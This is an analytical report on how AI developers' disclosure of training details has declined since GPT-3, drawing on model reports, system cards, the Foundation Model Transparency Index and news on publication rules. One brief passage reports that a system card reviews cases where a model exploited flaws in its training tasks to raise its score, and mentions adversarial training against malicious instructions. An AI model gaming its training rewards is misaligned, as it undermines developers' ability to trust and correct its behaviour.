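The table applies these items to nine documents. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, and Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) described Google's PaLM. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in 2023. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* followed in 2024. In 2025, Google published a full technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, and Google DeepMind published the shorter *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The last two documents are system cards from September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

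"Yes" means the document gives the value or describes the method in some detail. "Part" means it gives a general description, such as the type of chip but not the number of chips. The ratings for the two system cards cover only their sections on training.

| Document | Size | Architecture | Tokens | Data | Compute | Hardware | Optimiser | Post-training | Ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
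| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | n/a | Part |
| PaLM (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a | Part |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | Part | Part |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | No | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No |
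| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | No | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No | Part | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | No | No | No | Part | No | No | No | Part | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Part | No |

(GPT-3 and PaLM were raw text predictors, so their developers had no post-training to report.)

Four of the documents disclose most of the items on the list, and the other five disclose none. OpenAI and Google both disclosed nearly every item until 2022. OpenAI stopped with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google stopped two months later with PaLM 2. The change was sudden at these two companies, while Meta and DeepSeek were still publishing detailed reports at the end of 2024.

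Unlike the other models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are available for anyone to download. Anyone who has a model can count its parameters and inspect its layers, so the developer gains nothing by hiding them. OpenAI was similarly open about gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models it released in August 2025. Their model card gave the larger model's size (about 117 billion parameters), architecture and training time (2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips), none of which OpenAI discloses for its main models.

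The better test is therefore to compare models that the public couldn't download, and among these the decline in published detail is large. This group includes GPT-3 and PaLM, which OpenAI and Google still described in detail.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published its GPT-3 and GPT-4 reports less than three years apart. The GPT-3 report (Brown et al., 2020) lists the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for each of eight models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest, GPT-3 itself, had 96 layers. The report also gives the settings for Adam, the standard optimiser used to train it. The learning rate rose over the first 375 million tokens, then fell to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion tokens and stayed there.

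They also explained how they prepared the data. They started with 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary pages from text they considered high quality. The classifier's score determined how likely they were to keep each page, and the formula is in an appendix. This left 570 gigabytes. They then mixed in other sources, and sampled the better ones more often than their size would suggest:

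| GPT-3's training data | Tokens available | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from the web) | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

With these figures a reader can work out how much computing power the model took. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, so training costs about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters, to be exact, and saw 300 billion tokens:

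6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 GPT-3 paper, gives the total compute used to train the model, along with the calculation and the equivalent figures for 16 other models. It also reports that a bug left some test questions in the training data. Brown and colleagues couldn't afford to retrain the model, so they estimated how much the bug had affected the scores.

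"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, gives the type of chip used for training, NVIDIA's V100, but not the number. It describes two of the training datasets, Books1 and Books2, only as "internet-based books corpora", so readers outside OpenAI can't tell which books the datasets contain.

OpenAI's equivalent section for GPT-4 is two paragraphs long. *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the model as a transformer that OpenAI trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, and then tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI then lists what it left out, which is nearly everything on the checklist: "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar."

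The report does contain some research on training, in a section about predicting a model's performance in advance. OpenAI measured the loss, or average prediction error, of small models that it had trained in the same way as GPT-4, with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss and C is the compute. The constant c is the error that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately, and OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began. This is a useful result, because it means a lab can estimate what a very expensive training run will achieve before paying for it.

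But OpenAI didn't give the values of a, b and c, and it plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. A reader can see that a small model used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but not how much either model used. Other researchers could still apply the general method to their own models.

The report's sections on testing give a few more details. OpenAI had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data. It had also accidentally included parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, so it left that test out of its results. OpenAI gave multiple-choice exam questions to versions of the model with and without human feedback training, and the two did equally well on average. This is a limited form of ablation, so the table gives GPT-4 a "part" for this item.

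OpenAI attributed the omissions in *GPT-4 Technical Report* to competition with other developers and the risks that such large models could pose. It didn't say which reason applied to which detail, and the two are hard to separate because any detail that helps a rival train a similar model also helps someone who would use one to do harm. OpenAI said it also planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

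The GPT-4 report, with its system card, runs to 100 pages, compared with 75 for the GPT-3 paper. Most of the extra length covers the model's performance and risks.

### Llama 4 and the late Gemini reports

Meta kept publishing the older kind of report until 2024. Its Llama 3 paper gives the size of the largest model (405 billion parameters), the number of training tokens (15.6 trillion), and the compute (3.8 × 10²⁵ operations), which matches the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips and reported that the training run stopped 466 times during one 54-day period, mostly because of hardware faults. It also described several ablations, including one in which a final round of training on school mathematics problems greatly improved a small version of the model but made almost no difference to the largest one.

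Meta gave less detail about its training data than Brown and colleagues did. It reported that the text was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages, but it didn't list the sources.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card but no technical report. It gave the sizes of the two models it released, the number of tokens each was trained on and the hours of chip time. People could also inspect the architecture because both models were available to download. A researcher who counted only papers would miss this information and wrongly record that Meta had disclosed nothing.

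The detail missing from Llama 4's release was mostly about how Meta had trained the models. The blog post mentions MetaP, a technique Meta used to choose important training settings, such as the learning rate for each layer, but doesn't explain how it works. Meta would probably have given such a technique its own section in the Llama 3 paper. The change from Llama 3 to Llama 4 was therefore partly one of format, but Meta also published less detail.

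Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. A short model card followed about three weeks later, so anyone who checked in early April would have found neither the card nor the full technical report. Google's copy of that report, *Gemini 2.5*, is dated 17 June, 12 weeks after the release.

When the report came, it disclosed more than OpenAI had about GPT-4. It describes the architecture as a sparse mixture of experts, in which the network contains many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. It also names the chip, Google's TPU v5p, and explains how the training system handled hardware failures. But it omits the number of parameters, training tokens and experts, so readers can't estimate the training compute as they could for PaLM.

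Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes technical reports as "similar to academic papers" and model cards as a place for "essential information", and it refers readers to the technical report for more detail. A company that follows a card with a technical report is therefore much more open than one that publishes only a card, and a count of documents released would not show this difference.

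Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 cards for Gemini models with dates in 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on 13 October. Google said that its Gemini 3 Pro card had "more essential information" than earlier ones, and hoped that more detail on the training data would help developers. On the nine items, however, that card gets the same ratings as the Gemini 2.5 report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for what was then its most advanced model for complex tasks, has the same format.

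A card can also refer readers to another card for details. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for a robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2, with headings for architecture, training data and data processing. Under each heading, the card refers readers to the one for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model on which Gemini Robotics-ER 2 is built. Someone who rated the robotics card by its headings would greatly overestimate how informative it is.

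Google treats its downloadable Gemma models differently. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd et al., 2026) describes the latest family in 17 pages. The report appeared on 2 July 2026, three months after Google's model card for the same models. Several of the models' names include their size. "Gemma 4 26B A4B", for instance, has about 26 billion parameters and uses about four billion of them for each token. Google has never published a parameter count for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

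### Long system cards with little about training

Anthropic's cards show that length is a poor guide to technical detail. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, puts the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, at 319 pages. Yet *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

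Anthropic's card for the next version, Fable 5.1, has 210 numbered pages. Its table of contents shows how Anthropic divided them:

| Subject in the Fable 5.1 card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Training data and process | less than 1 |
| Catastrophic risks, including weapons and AI research | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 13 |
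| Alignment | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

Anthropic says that it used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated. It removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Four of the seven sentences in the paragraph on data describe how its web crawler behaves, such as whether it respects site owners' requests not to copy their pages. On post-training, Anthropic says only that it aimed to produce an assistant that behaves according to the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

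The training section of Anthropic's model cards hardly changes from one model to the next. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each card in detail, covered the training section in one sentence: "There are no meaningful differences between this section and previous iterations."

OpenAI's training section for GPT-6 Astra is shorter still, at about 110 words plus a note on comparing test scores. Most of the text describes OpenAI's reasoning models in general. OpenAI says that it trained the model on "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to remove personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. The section omits the three kinds of data source that OpenAI named in its GPT-5 card in August 2025: public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human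 trainers.

These cards have a different purpose from the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic uses its card to report whether a model has crossed the risk thresholds in its safety policy, and it has a compliance framework for new California and European Union laws on severe risks. Neither purpose requires it to publish a learning rate. The Fable 5.1 card contains far more safety information than the GPT-3 paper did in 2020, but OpenAI and Anthropic now usually publish no technical paper to go with a flagship model's card.

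A reader can still learn something about training from the rest of a card. Anthropic's alignment chapter includes a seven-page review of training data from Fable 5.1, which covers how often the model mentioned being graded and cases where it exploited flaws in its training tasks to get a better score. OpenAI says it used an automated attacker to train Astra to resist malicious instructions. These passages are about core methods as well as safety, and a checklist restricted to the training section misses them.

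Park's (2026) news analysis of the Astra card, *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, also refers to an "opaque recurrence architecture". If that description is accurate, it is a significant architectural detail that isn't in the section where a reader would expect it. The "no" for Astra's architecture is therefore one of the less certain ratings in the table.

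### DeepSeek's reports

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published much more detail than its American rivals. Its V3 report, from December 2024, gives the model's size (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token), the 14.8 trillion training tokens, the optimiser settings and the cluster of 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that this widely reported figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

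The report also includes ablations of two of the model's less common features. In one, DeepSeek trained otherwise identical models with and without an extra task, predicting the token after next, and compared their scores. Results like these are particularly useful to other developers because they indicate which parts of a design are worth copying.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a 22-page preprint describing its training. Nature published a version of the paper that September, after eight referees had reviewed it, and described R1 as the first major language model to go through peer review.

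The main method is simple enough to explain here. DeepSeek gave an early version of the model, R1-Zero, a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics question, and had it write 16 solutions. A program gave each solution a reward, r, mostly for whether the final answer was right. DeepSeek then compared each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

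Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

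Older methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how well the first was doing. Replacing it with the group average saves a lot of memory and computing time. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning to imitate, yet its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more. The Nature version came with long supplementary notes on the training data, settings and safety tests. It also put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again assuming $2 per chip-hour. In January 2026, DeepSeek replaced the original preprint with an 86-page version that included much of this material.

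DeepSeek has been far less open about the text it used to train the underlying model. In the V3 report, it called the data diverse and high quality and said it had raised the share of mathematics and code, but named hardly any sources. This is partly why Stanford University called DeepSeek "quite opaque" in its transparency index, despite the company's detailed papers. The index also scores subjects unrelated to training.

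DeepSeek kept publishing technical detail at least into the spring of 2026. Around the new year it published papers on two changes to the transformer, and in April it released a preview of its V4 models with the weights and a technical report. The report gives the size of the larger model (1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token), the amount of data (more than 32 trillion tokens) and the optimiser. This is about as much detail as DeepSeek gave for V3.

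Other Chinese developers have been less consistent. Alibaba wrote a technical report for its downloadable Qwen3 models in May 2025. That September, it launched a larger model, Qwen3-Max, but kept the weights private. In a blog post, Alibaba said the model had more than a trillion parameters but gave little detail on how it had trained it. As in the United States, the more detailed report accompanied the downloadable models.

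### Weaknesses of the checklist

The result depends on the choice of items. All nine cover how a developer built the model, so a safety document is bound to score low. If the items had instead covered tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts to break the safeguards and the model's behaviour during internal use, the Fable 5.1 card would rank near the top and the GPT-3 paper near the bottom.

The items also suit 2020 better than 2026. Most of them concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, where the important details include the tasks, how they are graded and the balance between them. The list covers all of this with a single item, "post-training method". A stricter list with five items on reinforcement learning would lower Llama 3's score but would hardly raise the scores of the recent system cards.

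Scorers could reasonably disagree about what earns a "part". For example, "Transformer" and "sparse mixture of experts" both count as partial descriptions of an architecture, although an engineer learns more from the second. If a "part" is worth half a "yes", GPT-3 scores 88%, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 each score 22%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 6%. If a "part" is worth nothing, GPT-3 scores 75% and the other three score zero. GPT-3 scores far higher either way, but the small differences among the recent models are not reliable.

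The date of the check also affects the ratings. The Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4 reports each came out about three months after the first release or model card. Companies also revise their documents after release. Anthropic changed its Fable 5 card, and OpenAI changed the Astra card on three days in its first month, correcting some scores on a medical test, removing a chart and adding appendices about other models. Google's list shows only the latest date for each card, not when the card first appeared or what Google has changed since. A careful study would save a copy of every document on the day of release and again some months later.

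Developers disclose some details outside their model reports. Over several days in February 2025, DeepSeek released much of the software it uses to run large clusters of chips, and engineers can read the code to learn details that no report mentions. Staff also describe methods in talks and interviews.

European law recently added another source by requiring companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5 and dates from 23 July 2026. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemma 4 and dates from 31 July. Both are separate from the model cards, so they don't count toward the checklist. Counting them would be unlikely to change the ratings much, because the official template lists the amount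 of text only in very broad bands. The highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which would cover both Llama 3 and a model trained on ten times as much text.

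## Transparency scores and databases of model disclosures

Two larger projects also track what developers disclose about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, and its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Most of that fall came from a change in which companies the index covered, but the frontier labs' scores fell too. Epoch AI's database lists the size, training data and training compute of hundreds of notable models, and Stanford HAI uses it for the yearly AI Index.

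### How the index works

Researchers from Stanford and several other universities started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It covers foundation models, large models such as GPT-4 that people can adapt to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presents the index as a way to tell whether developers become more or less transparent over time.

The team asks 100 yes-or-no questions, which it calls indicators, about each company's flagship model. The 2025 edition has 34 on the resources that went into the model (such as data, labour and chips), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company earns as much for stating which uses it prohibits as for describing the model's architecture in detail.

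The team picks companies that build prominent models, and tries to include different countries and kinds of model. In 2023 it searched the web for the answers. Since 2024 it has asked companies to answer in a report, which can include information they have never published. Only 7 of the 23 companies it contacted in 2025 agreed, down from 14 of 19 the year before. So the team wrote the reports for six others that it thought were too important to leave out.

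Two researchers score each answer separately, then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of answers. Each company then sees its draft scores and can dispute them, clarify an answer or disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this stage raised the average score by 9.7 points and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19.

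A general answer often scores zero. OpenAI said that it trained o3 on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index team's scored copy of OpenAI's answers, gives this answer a zero on disclosure of how the company acquired its data.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores for the first two editions, and Wan and colleagues list those for the third.

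| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

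(The table leaves out companies that the 2025 edition didn't score. Wan and colleagues also give 28 for Meta and 43 for Anthropic at one point, but only 31 and 46 produce their published average of 40.69.)

Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first place to last and OpenAI from second to fifth. OpenAI fell two places in 2024, even though its score rose by a point, because AI21 Labs and Anthropic improved much more. It fell one more place in 2025, when its score dropped by 14 points.

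The index team doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition yet. The project's main page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still presents the December 2025 scores as the latest. Wan and colleagues expected the European Union's new rule on training-data summaries to raise scores in 2026, and they wrote the 2025 indicators to match the official template. Part of any increase may therefore come from a legal duty.

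### How much of the fall is real

Bommasani and colleagues calculate that disclosures companies made during the scoring process added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, about two-thirds of the rise since 2023. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 with the same model. The gain in transparency was real, because companies made this information public. But they did so in answer to a questionnaire, so the gain is weak evidence of what they would have published on their own.

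The set of companies then changed in 2025. Five that had averaged 63 in 2024 dropped out, including Microsoft and the group behind StarCoder, an open model for writing code. Four newcomers averaged 22. The averages look quite different if the companies stay the same:

| Average score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |
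| The six scored every year | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 45 | 52 | 38 |

The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points, compared with 17 for the headline average, so changes in which companies were scored account for nearly two-thirds of the headline fall. The four frontier labs' average fell by more than 13 points, to below its 2023 level, although Meta accounts for over half of that drop.

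The questions changed as well. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and only 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. For each kind of data, a company now has to name only its five largest sources, and it can sometimes get a point by saying that a supplier holds the information. In *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI asks readers to keep the new criteria in mind when they compare the averages. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert criticized the index within weeks of the first edition, in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), and was later one of the outside reviewers of the 2025 indicators.

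Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. Secretive companies are less likely to take part, which explains some of this gap. But the gap was much smaller when Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators where the team could easily find the answer, such as whether the company releases its model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these, and the others averaged 3.5. A company that stops writing its own report can therefore lose points without publishing any less.

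Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is hard to interpret for this reason. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. It also replaced Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, with Medium 3, which it kept private. That change made Mistral less open, but nobody can say how much of the 37-point drop it caused.

Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence, because Meta wrote its own report both times. Wan and colleagues list several things Meta disclosed for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, including the training stages, the objective of each stage and the number of chips.

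The fairest comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues looked at how companies' answers to these had changed, but didn't add up the points. They give examples of information that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company answered the same question in 2025. The scored reports are public, so someone could calculate each company's total on the nine indicators. But a company could lose at most nine points on them, far fewer than Meta or Mistral lost overall.

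### Points for research methods

Most of the index has little to do with core AI research. Only three of the 2025 indicators are in the "Methods" group. They cover whether the company discloses all the stages of training, explains the objective of each stage, and releases code that others can use to train the model. About a dozen indicators relate to core research if we include those on architecture, data processing, the make-up of the data, and the compute and chips for the main training run. None of the indicators' published definitions mentions optimiser settings or ablations.

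The overall score can therefore be misleading about how much research a company discloses. OpenAI scored 35 in 2025 and DeepSeek 32, even though DeepSeek had explained how it trained its R1 model in enough detail for others to try the method. OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources and training, and DeepSeek at least 7. OpenAI made up the difference with points for its risk evaluations, safeguards and policies.

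The methods points were also fairly easy to get in the early editions. OpenAI received two of the four then available for GPT-4, even though it had explicitly declined to describe the training method in the model's technical report.

Still, the methods and compute groups are the most useful part of the index for measuring core research, because Wan and colleagues describe both as largely unchanged in 2025. The percentages in the two papers are enough to work out most of the points:

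| Company | Compute, 2024 | Compute, 2025 | Methods, 2024 | Methods, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 of 7 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Google | 1 of 7 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 4 | not given |
| Meta | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 of 7 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 4 | at most 2 of 3 |
| Mistral | 1 of 7 | 0 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| IBM | 7 of 7 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

The four frontier labs together earned eight points for compute in 2024 and three in 2025, even though the index had added compute questions, which could only have raised their total. They therefore either disclosed less or faced stricter marking. Meta and OpenAI certainly disclosed less, since Wan and colleagues record what each stopped reporting. Anthropic lost all its methods points, but this is weaker evidence that it disclosed less. The index team wrote the company's 2025 report, although Anthropic commented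 on the draft.

Wan and colleagues sometimes scored companies strictly. They list only IBM and Writer as disclosing training compute, even though a reader can estimate Llama 4's compute from Meta's model card, which reports 7.38 million hours of training on NVIDIA H100 chips.

Some companies explained why they withheld an answer. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and it wanted to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google said that exact figures for compute, combined with the number of parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and that the figures might help attackers reverse-engineer its models. These answers are direct evidence of strategic secrecy about model details, but they don't show whether either company also withholds research papers.

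### Models that anyone can download

Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition let people download their flagship model's weights: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. Only these five received the point for describing their model's architecture in detail, though anyone can inspect it anyway by downloading the model.

The weights reveal much less about how a company trained the model. They contain no record of the learning rate, the filters applied to the data or the experiments that failed. Many training procedures could produce models that perform equally well. Of the five companies, only IBM released code for training its model and described the data well enough for others to recreate it.

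Total transparency scores vary widely among companies that release their model weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. The number of downloadable models is therefore a poor measure of how much companies disclose about their methods.

### Training code and missing figures

Epoch AI's database covers more models over a longer period. A model qualifies if, for example, it set a new record, had historical significance or attracted many citations. Staff select the models by hand, so the database is not a complete list.

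The clearest yearly figures in the 2026 AI Index are about training code. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 had open-source code.

| Year | Notable models | Training code not released | Open-source training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | 25 (50%) | 22 (44%) |
| 2021 | 78 | 38 (49%) | 34 (44%) |
| 2022 | 91 | 54 (59%) | 31 (34%) |
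| 2023 | 119 | 76 (64%) | 30 (25%) |
| 2024 | 98 | 80 (82%) | 12 (12%) |
| 2025 | 95 | 80 (84%) | 4 (4%) |

(The numbers for 2020 to 2024 come from the labels on a chart, matched to years by their order. The remaining models had restricted or unknown access.)

The share of models with open-source training code fell by about 90% in five years. The share without any code changed most between 2023 and 2024, a year or more after OpenAI and Google stopped describing their main models in detail.

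Part of this change may come from industry's share of notable models, which has grown steadily over the past decade. In 2025, companies working without universities built 87 of the 95, and universities alone built one. Academics release code with their conference papers more often than companies do, so the total would have shifted towards unreleased code even if each group had kept releasing code at the same rate. Stanford HAI doesn't break down the code figures by sector, so they don't show how much of the change this explains.

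Code is also only one way to disclose a method. DeepSeek explained R1's training in a paper without releasing the full training code. A company could instead release code that is hard to use without the data and settings used with it.

Stanford HAI gives no yearly shares for the other details. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models. Known parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates actual growth. The models without known counts are likely to include some of the largest, so a chart of the known values can look flat even while models keep growing.

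In 2025, 5 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed the size of their training data, and 2 disclosed the compute for the final training run in a form that earned a point.

### Estimates by outsiders

Epoch AI fills many cells in its database with its own estimates, so counting the filled cells would give the wrong values for the missing shares. Stanford HAI's charts include values for GPT-4's training data, training time and compute, although OpenAI's report on the model disclosed none of them.

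Epoch AI estimates compute in three ways. If it knows the architecture and the amount of training data, it can count the arithmetic operations, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. If it knows about the hardware instead, it can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Suppose a news report reveals that a lab used 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the lab probably achieved 40% of that speed:

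10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

If the lab actually achieved 30%, the answer would be 2.6 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 4.3 × 10²⁵. The estimate is good enough for a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, and it doesn't require the lab to disclose anything.

When neither method is possible, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This estimate depends on what other developers disclosed. It can also hide the kind of discovery that core AI research aims for. If a lab finds a way to reach the same scores with half the compute and keeps it secret, the estimate will be about twice what the lab used.

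Better estimates can fill in missing entries in a database even as companies disclose less. For example, Stanford HAI can still chart the growth of training compute, though it notes that U.S. developers have recently not reported their own figures.

A useful yearly share would count a value only if the developer published it or the numbers needed to calculate it. It would also follow the same companies over time. OpenAI and Google built 31 of the 95 notable models in 2025, so the overall share could move by several points because these two released more models, even if no company changed what it discloses.

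## What researchers and companies say about publication rules

Employees know things that paper counts don't show, such as who has to approve a paper, why a manager turned one down, and which papers never came out. But only a few have spoken publicly or to reporters, and they probably aren't typical. Researchers whose papers are approved easily have little reason to call a journalist, and many of those who do talk have left or are thinking of leaving. Most ask for anonymity, so readers can't tell how close they were to the decisions. Companies are biased toward understating their restrictions, because they want to keep attracting scientists.

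### Google's 2023 rule

In May 2023, the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean had told Google's research division that February to hold back its papers until the company had turned the work into products. The article, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting. It also reported that Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

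Researchers working on language models had already seen the rules become stricter from December 2022, when Google executives issued a "Code Red" in response to ChatGPT. One former researcher described repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Some people left because of the restrictions. Others worried that rivals would publish the same discovery first, or that Google would use the approval process to suppress controversial papers, such as a 2020 study of the harms of large language models by the leaders of its Ethical AI team.

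Some employees did not mind Dean's announcement. Employees who watched it online responded with upbeat emoji, and one who attended said, "OpenAI was beating us at our own game." A reporter could therefore have gotten quite different impressions from different people in the same division.

Google's published response didn't address the rule. Its spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said that Google had set up a review process in 2018 and still applied it to the AI technologies it launched, which concerns products rather than papers. Fox Business also covered the story but relied on the Post, so it isn't an independent source. The Post interviewed 11 current and former employees about Google's wider push to launch products faster, but only two of its sources described Dean's instruction.

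It isn't clear what Google would do with a paper whose findings never reached a product. Under a literal reading of the rule, the paper would never be published. A more relaxed manager might release it at once because it had no commercial value to protect.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Seven current and former research scientists at the lab told the newspaper that tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish.

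Fewer people supported the more specific claims, according to the extract on Slashdot. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or papers that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others. Two people said researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish. Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they all relied on the same seven scientists. One of these articles, The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), added criticism from the head of a start-up.

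DeepMind held back papers about Gemini's weaknesses to protect its reputation, not to keep methods from rivals, who could build little on a paper that shows Gemini doing badly on a test. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, even though it would have embarrassed a competitor. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to avoid a public quarrel. Papers that compare finished models are evaluations, not core AI research, so this part of the testimony is little evidence of whether DeepMind still publishes its training methods.

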